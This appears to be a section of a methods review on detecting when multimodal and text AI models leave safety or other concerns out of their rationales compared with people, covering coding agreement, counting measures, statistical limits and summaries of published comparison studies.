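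Percent agreement can be misleading when coders look for omissions, because the concern at issue is rare in the model's rationales. Suppose that both coders mark privacy in one rationale out of 100, each marks it alone in two others, and neither marks it in the remaining 95. They agree 96% of the time, but kappa is only 0.31. The low kappa is appropriate, because they agreed on just one of the five rationales in which either coder saw privacy. *The Complexity of Procedural Fidelity in Precision Teaching* reports a similar gap for two coders, who agreed 97.85% of the time but had a kappa of 0.41.

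If neither coder ever marks burns, kappa is undefined, because chance agreement is 1 and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. Halpin points out that nobody can check how consistently coders apply a code they never use. Perfect agreement that the model never mentions burns therefore doesn't show that the coders would have recognised a mention. Mixing in the human rationales helps, because people mention burns often. Researchers can also plant some rationales that mention burns and are written in the model's style. If the coders catch those, a count of zero for the model's real rationales is much easier to believe.

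Basic kappa also assumes that each unit gets exactly one category, but many rationales mention several concerns. Statisticians have developed versions that allow for this, including those in *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2025) and *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification*. It is simpler to treat each concern as a separate yes-or-no question and report a kappa for each. This also reveals poor agreement on an important category, which a single kappa could hide if the other 19 were easy to code.

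Usually two coders both read 10–25% of the material, and one of them codes the rest. That overlap is too small to establish that the rationales omit a concern. If both coders read six of 60 model rationales, only one person reads the other 54, and a finding of "no mentions" might depend on how that person read two ambiguous sentences. Most rationales are short, so both coders can read them all.

### Settling differences

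Coders often settle their differences by talking them over. Halpin warns that the more senior or more insistent coder may win, or that the two may trade concessions. Halpin recommends that a third person who knows the subject hear both explanations and decide, and that the team record each change to the codebook with its date and reason. *Attempting rigour and replicability in thematic analysis of qualitative research data* (2019) says that many articles give no detailed account of their coding, which makes the work hard for others to repeat.

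The coders then apply the revised codebook. Krippendorff, whom Halpin cites, would rather have a new coder do this. That makes sense, because the original coders may now agree because of things they discussed but never wrote into the rules. Researchers should publish the level of agreement from before the discussion, since the discussion settles every disagreement.

Not all researchers think statistics on agreement between coders are worth having. Only about one in nine of the qualitative papers that McDonald and colleagues sampled from two major conferences on human-computer interaction reported one. They consider such statistics out of place where the researcher's own interpretation is the point of the study, and reflexive thematic analysis, which takes this view of interpretation, rejects them altogether. But McDonald and colleagues do think the statistics are useful when several coders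 apply an existing codebook and report numbers, such as a finding that people mention burns in 70% of rationales and a model in 4%.

High agreement between coders doesn't make the coding correct. Two coders who have learned to treat "the child is close" as description will agree every time, but if most of the writers meant it as a warning, both coders will usually be wrong.

### Counting concerns

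Once the codes are final, the most useful number is the mention rate, the share of rationales that mention a given concern. Many studies instead report the category share, the number of mentions of that concern divided by all coded mentions.

A model can have a higher mention rate for a concern than people do but a lower share. Suppose a model lists the same five concerns in every rationale, including safety, while each person names just one concern and 60% of them name safety. The model's mention rate for safety is 100%, but safety's share of the concerns it lists is only 20%. For people, both figures are 60%. Someone who saw only the shares would think the model neglects safety, although it mentions safety in every rationale. Shares are a reasonable guide to relative emphasis when people and the model name about the same number of concerns, but they are a poor way to look for omissions.

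To compare whole profiles of concerns, Machidon and colleagues use the mean absolute deviation. For each of K categories, it takes the difference between the model's share and the people's share, ignores the sign, and averages:

D = (1/K) × Σ |model's share − people's share|.

If the people in the last example split their remaining 40% evenly among the other four concerns, D is (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.16. Adding five categories that nobody used would halve D to 0.08, so values are comparable only within the same codebook. D can also be low even when the model omits a concern. If privacy gets 10% of people's mentions and none of the model's, that gap adds only 0.005 to D in a codebook with 20 categories.

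Jaccard overlap compares two sets of concerns about the same case. It is the number of concerns that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either. If a person mentions burns and helpfulness and the model mentions helpfulness and tidiness, they share one concern out of three, so the overlap is 0.33. Extra concerns lower the overlap even when the model names everything the person named. For example, a model that names five concerns, including the only one the person named, scores 0.2.

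An overlap score is hard to interpret without a human benchmark. On everyday moral cases, Machidon and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.35 between people and models, compared with only 0.42 between people.

### Allowing for length and chance

A long rationale is more likely to mention burns than a short one, simply because it has more sentences. If every sentence has a 5% chance of mentioning them, a one-sentence rationale will do so 5% of the time and a six-sentence rationale 26% of the time. The easiest control is to ask people and the model for the same number of sentences. If the rationales already exist, researchers can compare only those of similar length. They can also cut the longer ones short, but that can remove the reasons of writers who describe the picture first.

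A difference in length between people's rationales and the model's doesn't always weaken the evidence. If people mention burns in 15-word notes and the model doesn't in 90 words, brevity can't explain the omission. If the people wrote the longer texts, it may well explain it.

A concern that never appears in a sample of rationales may still appear in a small share of the model's rationales overall. Suppose coders find no mention of burns in 60 independent rationales. If the model's true mention rate were 5%, the probability of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046. At the usual 95% confidence level, researchers can therefore rule out a true rate above about 5%, but not a rate of 2% or 3%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of rationales, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 rationales with no mention.

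The 5% limit assumes that the 60 rationales are independent. If they are three answers to each of 20 pictures, and the answers to any one picture are nearly always alike, they provide closer to 20 rationales' worth of evidence, and the limit rises to about 14%. Coders' mistakes also raise the limit. If coders catch only four in five mentions, the limit for 60 independent rationales is about 6%.

None of this matters much when people mention burns in 70% of their rationales, because a model's rate of 5% would still be far lower, but it matters a lot for the claim that the model "never" mentions burns.

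### Comparing case by case

Some pictures make almost everyone think of burns, perhaps because steam is rising from the pan. Comparing people with the model separately on each picture removes this variation. It also shows when people and the model mention a concern at similar rates overall but for different pictures.

Suppose researchers have one human rationale and one model rationale for each of 50 pictures:

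| | Model mentions burns | Model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Person mentions burns** | 20 | 9 |
| **Person doesn't** | 1 | 20 |

People mention burns in 58% of the pictures and the model in 42%. In 40 pictures, either both mention burns or neither does, so those pictures don't show which mentions burns more. Of the other ten, only the person mentions burns in nine and only the model in one. If both were equally likely to mention burns, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time, the same chance as getting nine or more of the same side in ten coin tosses. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test.

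A difference between the model and people still needs to be compared with the differences among people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual method of making this comparison gives model judges an unfair advantage. That method measures how well a judge's ratings agree with the median of a human panel, then compares the result with the agreement among individual panel members. A median smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than one person's ratings. The paper instead uses a matched human baseline, which compares each rater with the median of the others.

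In one test, six people and GPT-4, an older model, rated how well programmers' notes explained the reason for a code change. On the half of the notes that people disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The matched human baseline was 0.57, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Agreement among the individual raters was only 0.40, and comparing GPT-4's score with that figure made it seem to agree with people more than they agreed with one another.

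Selecting the notes that people disagreed about had also helped GPT-4, because the raters were bound to look inconsistent on those notes. When three raters picked out the disputed notes and the other three supplied the baseline, GPT-4's lead shrank to 0.03. In a similar test with code summaries, He and colleagues replaced the model with a held-out person, who also appeared to beat the other humans, and by more than the model did.

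He et al. worked with ratings, but the idea also applies to reasons. With 20 people and 50 pictures, for example, researchers can hold out one person and find the pictures for which at least half of the other 19 mention burns. They then count how often the held-out person mentions burns for those pictures, and how often the model does. They repeat this for all 20 people. If every person scores between 45% and 90% and the model scores 4%, the model is unlike any of them. If two of the 20 also score about 4%, the model still omits something that the group stresses, but so do those two people.

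Selection can also create a false omission. A researcher who checks 20 concerns and reports the one with the largest gap will tend to pick a concern that people happened to mention unusually often in that sample. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the concerns using half the people and measure the gap using the other half, much as He and colleagues did with their raters.

### Sorting omissions by kind

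A yes-or-no code for burns gives the same mark to a rationale that ignores the child and one that nearly mentions the danger. Martin-Boyle and colleagues developed a finer classification for a different task, answering questions about scientific papers. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers, and Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, answered them using passages from the papers. The scheme has 20 types of error in seven groups. It separates incomplete answers from incorrect ones because an answer can be true and still leave out something essential. An answer that is both gets both labels.

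Major omissions are the most serious kind of incomplete answer. Some are structural, where the answer skips a whole section, a whole paper or the main point. For example, when asked about the limitations of a modelling approach, the model discussed the computing involved but missed the paper's central point that the number of combinations grows exponentially. Other major omissions leave out a necessary part, such as a piece of a definition or an event in a timeline.

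Subtle omissions are missing details in an answer that covers the right topics. The model correctly listed four measurements engineers had made of some microphones, but it left out specifications such as the sound level used for calibration. The scientists thought the answer was misleading without these. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that a subtle omission can do as much harm as a major one, because the answer looks sufficient.

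The same distinctions work in the kitchen:

| Kind of omission | What the rationale does |
|---|---|
| Structural | Calls the robot helpful and never mentions the child |
| Missing part | Mentions the child but not that the pan is hot |
| Subtle | Mentions a risk of burns but not that the handle is within the child's reach |

Any sensible codebook counts the structural case as an omission of burns and the subtle case as a mention. Coders need a rule for the case in between. Recording the kind of omission next to the yes-or-no code keeps information that a designer could use, because a designer who learns that the handle is within reach knows what to change.

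Martin-Boyle and colleagues then had ten other scientists review answers about their own papers, first without help and then with a checklist based on the scheme. Eight noticed unaided that an answer had missed the main point. Only one noticed invented details in a citation unaided, but eight did with the checklist. The scientists always used the checklist second, so some of the improvement may be due to a second look.

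Some of the scientists worried that readers who didn't know a paper couldn't tell when an answer had skipped an important part of it. Coders who see only the rationales have the same problem. "The robot is helpful and tidy" seems like a complete explanation to anyone who hasn't seen the picture, so coders should look at the picture before they classify the omission.

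## What comparisons on images and video have found

The most direct evidence of an omission would be a study in which people and a multimodal model judged the same pictures, coders sorted both sets of reasons by hand, and people repeatedly mentioned safety while the model didn't. No such study seems to exist yet. Some researchers have coded both sets of reasons by hand but didn't ask about safety specifically, and others asked about safety but collected very few reasons from people.

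### Crossing the road in front of a driverless car

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study*, came closest in method. They rented an automated car and had 20 people living in Japan decide when to cross in front of it. The car stopped in three of each person's six trials and drove on in the other three. It either gave no signal or showed its intentions with a strip of green or red light or a pair of animated eyes that looked at the pedestrian or away.

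Twenty simulated pedestrians then did the same task. The researchers gave a multimodal model one persona per participant, based on that person's answers to a questionnaire about their background, personality and feelings about self-driving cars. They had filmed the approaching car from five points along the last 3.2 metres before the road. Every second, the model watched a clip and chose whether to keep walking, and the next clip was the one filmed from the point the model had reached.

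Afterwards, the people and the personas answered the same open questions about what the eyes meant, what the lights meant and how they made their decisions when the car had no display. One experimenter grouped the personas' answers into themes by hand. Another did the same for the people's answers without seeing the first set of themes.

| Themes in people's answers | Themes in the model's answers |
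|---|---|
| The eyes show that the car has noticed the pedestrian | Same |
| The lights work like traffic lights | Same |
| Strong sunlight makes the lights hard to see | Same |
| Relying on speed and distance alone causes anxiety, and displays reassure | Displays reduce mental effort and uncertainty |
| The eyes and the lights are both ambiguous | Missing |
| Some people prefer the lights and others the eyes | Missing |

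Gui and colleagues count the first four as matches. The fourth match is generous, because a pedestrian can be uncertain whether a car will stop without being anxious about it. Researchers using a codebook with a separate entry for fear might have recorded an omission there. But each theme condenses 20 sets of answers, and some of the personas may have mentioned anxiety explicitly. The list of themes doesn't show whether any did, or how often.

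The missing theme about ambiguity is more worrying for safety. Two people thought the eyes pointed in the direction the car was about to drive. They would take eyes turned towards them to mean that the car was coming their way, when the eyes are supposed to mean that they can cross. Three people found the green light unclear, and one wondered whether it was meant for the pedestrian or the car. A designer who consulted only the personas wouldn't have learned that pedestrians could misread either display.

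People's behaviour fits this account. On average they started to cross after 5.07 seconds and the personas after 5.25, which is no real difference. But when the researchers looked at the six conditions separately, a difference stood out in one, where the car had eyes and stopped. They suspect that people interpreted the gaze in different ways.

Even so, this isn't an omission as defined earlier, because two or three people out of 20 aren't a group that stresses a concern. The sample is also too small to show that the model never raises the misreading of the eyes. If a tenth of its answers would mention it, a set of 20 independent answers would still have about a 12% chance of leaving it out. Chance is a weaker explanation for the missing preferences, since five people expressed one. But none of the open questions asked which display people preferred. People volunteered their preferences,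 while the model, as Gui and colleagues observe, answered only what they had asked.

The personas were fairly uniform in other ways too. Their crossing times varied less than half as much as people's, and all 20 rated their own behaviour 5 out of 5 for genuineness. Gui and colleagues describe the model as a "consensus engine" and advise against relying on it to find overlooked usability problems.

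In an early version of the personas, the researchers pasted in the questionnaire answers almost unchanged, and one persona refused to cross at a green light because its neuroticism score was low. They rewrote the personas to remove such reasoning. Otherwise, coders would have found rationales mostly about personality traits, with little about cars, and might have blamed the model for omissions that the prompt had caused.

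The comparison has two other weaknesses. The people stood a few steps from a moving car, while the model was given clips of one, so they didn't judge quite the same cases. A different person also coded each set of answers, so some of the differences between people and the model could come from the coders.

### Robots on the streets of Seoul

Jang and colleagues asked which street looked safer, so a rationale in their study could leave out a particular danger but not safety altogether.

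One study used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to edit photographs of three streets in Seoul, ranging from a main road to a local one. Each street appears by day and at midnight, with either no robot, a small wheeled delivery robot or a two-legged humanoid, for a total of 18 images. The edits also removed all vehicles, so there was no traffic to worry about. Two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 26B, compared the images as 500 personas, and 25 people made the same 18 comparisons. The model figures below come from personas matched to these people by gender and age group.

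| Choice | People | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot over no robot | 59% | 53% | 48% |
| Humanoid over no robot | 28% | 13% | 37% |
| Humanoid over delivery robot | 24% | 4% | 7% |

People and models disagreed most when the choice was between the two robots. People picked the humanoid in 36 of 150 trials and the models hardly ever did, so the models were more cautious here. But Gemma was less cautious than people at night when the choice was between the humanoid and a street with no robot. People chose the humanoid in 19% of daytime trials and 37% of night-time trials, while Gemma chose it in 8% and 65%. These figures could be used to argue either that models underrate the danger of robots or that they overrate it.

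To find out what lay behind the choices, two of the researchers read 100 of the models' rationales and drew up five topics:

1. Collision or a blocked path
2. Threat or unfamiliarity
3. Openness, visibility or lighting
4. Surveillance, company or protection
5. The robot's function, or trust in technology

Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, then assigned up to three of these topics to each of 17,998 rationales. When Gemma compared daytime streets with and without the delivery robot, collisions and blocked paths made up 74% of the topics. When it chose a street with no robot over one with the humanoid, threat or unfamiliarity made up 73% by day and 94% at night. When it chose the humanoid, protection made up more than 90% both by day and at night. Qwen's rationales showed the same pattern less strongly. For example, when Qwen chose the humanoid, protection made up 57% of the topics by day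 and 78% at night.

These figures are category shares, and they partly reflect the instructions. The prompt described the humanoid as a robot that patrols the street for security and helps pedestrians who need assistance, which gave models a reason they could cite for choosing it. The human respondents read the same description, but at least one, a woman in her thirties, still wrote that the humanoid made her especially uneasy because its purpose and role were hard to know.

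The models' topics cover much of what the 15 people wrote in their optional remarks, including robots blocking a narrow road, a humanoid being scary at night, and the comfort of having something to rely on in the dark. But two men also wrote that a robot might malfunction. One of them had watched a video of a humanoid moving dangerously after a fall and didn't want to be close to one. Jang and colleagues think worries about malfunction and unfamiliarity help explain why people chose the humanoid at night less often than Gemma did.

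The models did not leave out unfamiliarity, since it is in one of the topics drawn from their rationales. They may have left out malfunction, but the coding can't show whether they did, because none of the five topics is about it. Codebooks built only from model texts usually have this limitation. A rationale that mentioned malfunction could have been coded under threat, which includes unpredictable movement, or under collision. It probably wouldn't have been coded under technology, since that topic's definition mentions only reassuring thoughts, such as that the robot is a simple machine or that people can control it. Searching the rationales for the Korean words for "malfunction" and "breakdown" would be a quick way to find out more.

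Even if the search found nothing, two remarks from a group of 25 respondents, none of them in their forties or over 60, wouldn't establish that people in general emphasize malfunction. Nobody can tell which streets prompted the worry, either.

*GRACE* (2024), an older project on socially appropriate robot behaviour, drew a quite different list of topics from people's explanations. Researchers sorted annotators' reasons for finding a robot's action appropriate or not into nine categories. These include safety, how close the robot is, how crowded the place is, whether the person is busy and whether the robot is capable, which would cover a remark about malfunction. *GRACE* aimed to use people's explanations to improve a language model's predictions in scenes where people would disagree, not to compare them with the model's own explanations. But a researcher could code both with the same nine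 categories.

When Jang and colleagues repeated a question exactly, the models made the same choice about four times in five. When they swapped the positions of the two images, this fell to about three in four. For Qwen's choices between the delivery robot and no robot, it fell to 52%, about what chance would produce. The models wrote their reason before their choice, so a changed choice probably came with a changed reason. A reader who has seen only one rationale for a close call therefore knows little about what the model would usually mention.

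### The words models use for unsafe streets

Jang and colleagues told the models what to think about, but *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025) left that open to see what the models would pick out for themselves. Each model labelled a street image safe or unsafe and gave exactly three keywords. The researchers then mapped which of the 25 most frequent keywords tended to appear together.

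For every model mapped, the keywords for unsafe streets formed more distinct themes than the keywords for safe ones, and the themes were most separate in the largest models. On a scale of how cleanly a network divides into clusters, LLaVA 1.6 7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored about 0.15, Qwen2.5 VL 72B scored 0.21 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.24. So the models, especially the large ones, identified several kinds of problem with a street and not just a general impression of danger.

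That is mildly reassuring, but the maps contain only the models' keywords. To find an omission, a researcher would have to compare them with keywords or reasons that people gave for the same images. The format also excludes any concern that a model always ranks fourth, and a concern that is crucial on a handful of streets but irrelevant on the others is unlikely to reach the top 25.

### Warnings and reasons in video

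Danger often depends on what is about to happen, which a still picture can't show. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (2026) tested how well six multimodal models warn of danger in real road footage, and compared their warnings with those of people who saw the same frames. People often warned before the moment annotators had marked as the start of the hazard. All six models were less reliable than the average person at telling that moment from the lead-up to it.

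The researchers then edited the dangerous road user out of 207 clips. If a warning was about that road user, it should disappear after the edit. Across the models, 49–77% of the warnings before impact disappeared, so between about a quarter and a half remained. Some of these remained because the edits didn't always work. Two coders therefore checked the edits on 100 pairs of clips, and an observer who didn't know which clips had been edited judged them for danger. The models that warned most readily still gave warnings when the edit had succeeded and the observer saw nothing to justify one.

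*Same Clip, Different Moment* studies warnings rather than written reasons, so it can't show that a rationale omits anything. But it does show that a shared verdict is weak evidence of shared reasons. Suppose people and a model both call a robot's action in a kitchen risky, and people do so because of a child in the scene. If the model still calls the action risky after the child is edited out, it had some other reason for agreeing with people.

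*RiskCueBench* (2026) does examine the reasons. It tests whether models can predict from early signs that a video will turn dangerous, in four settings that include car crashes and arson. People scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on this task. For each video, people had also described the risk and listed the visible objects that pointed to it. A Gemini model then rated how closely the other models' reasoning related to the listed objects.

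Models tended to predict correctly when they mentioned those objects. When they were wrong, they sometimes justified their answer with irrelevant or misleading details. This is worse than only missing the danger, because it gives the reader a plausible explanation of why everything is fine.

This is decent evidence that models leave out the cues people point to, but mostly in cases where the model also got the answer wrong. A correlation between good reasons and right answers is little help in estimating how often a model gives the right answer and still leaves out the main danger, as in the kitchen example. Some videos may also be difficult, and an unclear video could lead to both a poor reason and a wrong prediction without one causing the other.

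### Privacy, dislike and other objections

The clearest case of people raising concerns that models left out comes from design research. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) used 29 tests that organisations had run with a total of 2,073 people. The participants saw alternative versions of a design, such as a web page, a notification or an illustration, picked the one they preferred and answered follow-up questions. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.2, then went through the same steps with the same images. In the main set-up, the model received a description of the whole audience and produced answers for 20 respondents at a time.

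The researchers compared the written answers by thematic analysis. People sometimes objected to a design for personal reasons, such as that it involved information they didn't want to share. The models never raised objections like this. People also said that they disliked all the options and complained about unfamiliar wording, and the models did neither. A company would want to hear about privacy concerns before it launched the page.

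Politeness doesn't fully explain the omissions, because the models often paired a generic compliment with a generic complaint, as in "Visibility is great, but makes me hesitant to recommend". That comment leaves out the reason for the hesitation. Many of their other answers read like general guidelines, such as advice to make the page more accessible to non-native speakers.

GPT-4.1's most popular option matched people's in 53% of the 78 tasks, and GPT-5.2's in 65%. But the models' reasons differed from people's whether or not the choices matched, so the reasons didn't differ only because the models preferred other designs. Kuric and colleagues also had the model answer as one described person at a time, which is how Jang and colleagues set up their personas. The spread of choices then differed significantly from people's in 91% of tasks, compared with 44% when the model answered for the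 whole audience, and the written answers became more like one another.

Themes alone don't show how many people objected, though. If only three of the 2,073 people minded sharing their information, it would be unsurprising that the models didn't mention this concern. Only 36% of the tasks included a direct question about the reason for the choice. In others, participants said, for example, what the chosen option made them think of. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, whose platform hosted the tests. The company's business is research with real participants, so it has some interest in finding that models can't replace them.

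Still, the finding fits with the neglect of privacy that Han and colleagues saw in models' choices between robot actions.

### Knowledge from outside the picture

Tan and colleagues provide the firmest numbers, though they studied forgery rather than safety. They collected 1,574 free-text explanations from people trying to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, and 5,599 from four multimodal models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned up to three codes to each explanation.

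Roughly one in five human explanations cited intuition or everyday experience, which the models' explanations almost never did. One person appealing to intuition, for example, wrote that a picture looked real but felt off. Because people often left the explanation blank, one in five explanations is about 12% of all trials, still far more than the models' rate, which for intuition was under 1%. The models could have cited intuition, since it was on the list of reasons in their prompt.

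An AI-generated picture of burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes shows why experience can matter. A participant called it fake because nobody would serve burnt food with perfectly good tomatoes. All four models called it real, with a confidence of 6 or 7 out of 7. GPT-5.1 wrote about the natural look of the textures, the lighting and the small imperfections, which may all have been accurate, but it didn't address whether anyone would make such a meal.

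The models also had stock phrases for pictures they judged real. In 96% of these cases, GPT-5.1 wrote something like "no AI artifacts visible" without naming any feature particular to the image. Qwen3-VL-235B did this in 79% of cases, the two Gemini models in 45% and people in 14%. The figures cover only images judged real, so the differences between the models and people are not merely due to the models' stronger tendency to call an image real.

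More human reasons might not have improved the models' judgements. People wrongly rejected 51% of genuine receipts, citing creases, warped paper and gut feeling, although genuine thermal paper also creases and warps. The models never called a real photograph fake, but they accepted most of the better forgeries. The same intuitions that exposed the toast also led people to reject many genuine receipts, so leaving out intuition is only sometimes a fault.

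The comparison calls for some care. The prompt told the models that they were experts at analysing images and asked for one or two sentences, while the people were ordinary volunteers with no such role. An expert told to be brief may prefer to write about shadows and edges. Almost all the human explanations were also translated from Chinese. But chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide across thousands of model explanations.

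Consulting a second model may not help much, either, because the four models tended to be right and wrong about the same images. All four missed the same 39% of the forgeries. If their errors had been independent, models of the same average ability would have had about 10% in common. These figures concern verdicts rather than explanations, but they give reason to doubt that another model would have mentioned the toast.

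*Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology* (2026) found a related difference in wording when people and eight models explained the meaning of the same video clips. The models mostly narrated what was on the screen, favouring words like "video", "scene" and "person", while people wrote down the inference that made sense of it, favouring "because", "supposedly" and "instead". The models also reused more phrases, with 15–24% of the three-word phrases in an explanation reappearing in their explanations of other clips, compared with 5–8% for people.

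A model with this habit would probably write that the child is close to the pan, whereas a person would write that the robot should wait because the child is close to the pan. Under a strict codebook, whether the model counts as omitting burns would then depend on its prose style as well as its concerns. The difference in style is also hard to hide from coders. Even when the researchers kept only function words and punctuation, a simple classifier could usually tell people's explanations from models'.

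### When models mention more than people

Models can also err by mentioning too much. For *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,227 photographs from an online forum where photographers ask for feedback, along with three critiques of each by forum members. Eight open models and GPT-5.5 critiqued the same photographs. The models covered nearly every aspect of photography in their critiques, while the forum members picked out a few points.

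Judged by mentions alone, people left out more concerns than the models did. This is partly because the models wrote more. People wrote 54 words on average and the models wrote 101 to 151, though the prompt asked for 50 to 150. But the models still covered a wide range of concerns when the researchers asked for critiques of about human length. A model that covers composition, lighting, colour and focus in 50 words can't say much about any of them, so a high mention rate doesn't show that a concern influenced the model's judgement.

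People have a good reason to be selective. A photographer who hears about one serious flaw knows what to fix, and other forum members can add what the first critic left out. If three people write different critiques, most concerns will be missing from at least one, but together they may cover everything. The models also wrote three critiques per photograph, but these tended to repeat one another.

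Software can compare texts faster than people can code thousands of critiques by hand, but in this study a common similarity measure detected shared topics and missed disagreement about what was wrong with the picture. It scored the models' critiques as closer to people's (0.59 to 0.65) than people's critiques were to one another (0.51). But when two human annotators and four model judges rated whether pairs of critiques made the same points, the averages for the nine models were between 1.8 and 2.6 out of 5, or around "mostly different".

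When Ghiasvand and colleagues withheld the photograph from the models, the similarity scores barely changed. Much of the apparent agreement therefore came from the photographer's title and description, and from a general way of writing critiques. The same could happen in a study of safety reasons. If the prompt says that a robot is carrying a hot pan through a family home, a model might mention burns without using anything in the image. Ghiasvand and colleagues also tried giving the models the wrong photograph, and a study of safety reasons could easily include both checks.

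Smaller models also often presented a probable mistake as a deliberate artistic choice and stayed positive throughout, while people diagnosed the problem and suggested a remedy. GPT-5.5 and the larger open models did name the defect. Counting topics would not reveal this difference, because a small model could mention lighting as often as people do without ever passing on their complaint that the face is too dark. It might mention the child in the kitchen only to say how homely the scene looks.

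## What comparisons on written cases have found

Studies that use only text tend to be larger, because written cases and people's reasons for judging them are cheaper to collect than staged scenes or street photographs. Text-only studies also help to explain the results of studies that use images. A model that leaves burns out of its rationale for a photograph may have misread the picture, but that can't be the reason if it also leaves them out for a written case that describes a child playing next to a hot pan.

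The writer of a case chooses which facts to include, so the model has less to pick out for itself. A model that mentions burns after reading about a child could still miss the child in a photograph. If a model omits a concern when judging a written case, that is therefore good evidence that the problem isn't only visual, but finding no omissions in written cases is weak evidence about how it handles pictures.

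### How wide a range of reasons models give

The largest comparison draws on a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 of these dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, about 32 per dilemma, each with a reason. They asked ten models, none newer than early 2025, whether the behaviour was acceptable and why. Each model answered each dilemma as many times as there were human judgements of it.

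A separate model extracted the values that each rationale appealed to, such as honesty or care. Software grouped the resulting 3,783 different expressions, and five annotators refined the groups into 60 values. The ten values that the models used most made up 81.6% of all their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Nine values are on both lists, so the models mostly use values that people also use often, but rely on them far more heavily. Autonomy, for example, accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

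Russo and colleagues also measured how widely the values were spread within each dilemma, on a scale from 0 (every mention is of the same value) to 1 (all the values come up equally often). People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46, and the gap was wider on dilemmas that divided the commenters.

The models' verdicts were also furthest from people's on those dilemmas. When people were almost evenly split, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points, because even the best models often settled on one answer, usually "acceptable". A model that nearly always defends the person who posted will tend to leave out the reasons of those who objected, which may explain some of the missing values.

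The study's design probably widens the gap too. About 32 people commented on each dilemma, and they will usually give more varied reasons than one model asked 32 times. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma more abstractly, to stop the models from reciting comments from their training data, and only the models read the retelling. If it left out a child's age, for example, people could have raised that as a concern but the models couldn't.

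Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found what looks like the opposite. They used MoReBench, a set of 500 public dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good moral analysis should cover. On 100 of these dilemmas, ordinary analyses by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 68–72% of the available marks. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write the lists instead, as the philosophers had, the models' lists covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points. Four small models improved even more, from 54–58% to 81–86%.

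So a model that leaves a point out of an ordinary answer can often produce it when asked for a list. In the kitchen example, a model whose rationale leaves out burns might well include them if asked what a good judge of the scene should consider. The size of the improvement is less certain, because a model decided whether each list made the same points as the philosophers. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored 81%, which suggests that the grading model accepted some loose matches.

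The models' lists also contained many points that the philosophers' lists didn't. Zhu and Lazar compared lists by 11 models with the philosophers' lists for 100 cases. They counted a point as unique to one side only if a measure of text similarity and GPT-5.4 both classified it that way.

| Kind of point | Only philosophers raised it | Only models raised it |
|---|---|---|
| What would happen, including harms and benefits | 917 | 878 |
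| Practical wisdom, or how to frame the dilemma | 542 | 2,559 |
| Humility about what one knows | 285 | 829 |
| Autonomy, rights and duties | 237 | 397 |
| What someone's role requires or rules out | 176 | 173 |
| All points, including other kinds | 2,542 | 5,748 |

Each model raised roughly five extra points per case, against two from the philosophers. Zhu and Lazar had picked the 100 cases where the similarity measure found the most points unique to the philosophers. Because this choice favours the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar expect the models' lead to be larger across all 500 cases.

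The models' lead is partly due to length. In a random sample of 100 cases, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 points per case, the most of the 11 models, while the philosophers wrote about 23. Many of the models' extra points also concern how to reason rather than what is at stake. For example, 816 of them are about connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and 597 are about presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. Zhu and Lazar accept that some philosophers wouldn't count such points as moral considerations. Without the rows for practical wisdom and humility (admitting uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective), the totals are 2,360 for the models and 1,715 for the philosophers, which lowers the ratio from 2.3 to 1.4.

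Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are significantly more capable of moral reasoning about structured dilemmas than people had believed. They allow that a model could do well on these dilemmas and still fail in messier settings where it has to work out for itself what matters. Their conclusion is reasonable as a claim about which concerns models can raise. It is also compatible with the narrow range of values in the Reddit study, because a model that can list many concerns may still use the same few in a short rationale, so someone who reads only the rationale won't see the others.

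### Whether models play down harm

Both studies have categories close to safety. In the Reddit study, people mentioned inclusivity in their rationales 41% more often than the models did, convenience 19%, communication 16%, protection 14% and child welfare 7%. Protection and child welfare are closest to the worry about the child in the kitchen, and both gaps are small.

They look even smaller beside the contrast between 81.6% and 35.2%. The 50 values outside people's top ten make up 64.8% of people's mentions and at most about 22% of the models'. Yet people mentioned each of those values at most 41% more often than the models did. Both can be true only if the models made at least twice as many mentions in total. The models may therefore have raised child welfare almost as often as people did, among many more mentions of autonomy and care.

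Machidon and colleagues asked people and models to choose from ten principles to explain why an everyday action was wrong. Both chose avoiding harm most often. It made up 41.3% of people's choices and 34.7% of those by the study's three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. These models chose respect more often than people did (25.7% against 18.4%), and promise-keeping and truthfulness less often. The paper's conclusion says that models emphasise safety, among other concerns, but safety wasn't one of the ten principles, and the frontier models chose avoiding harm less often than people did.

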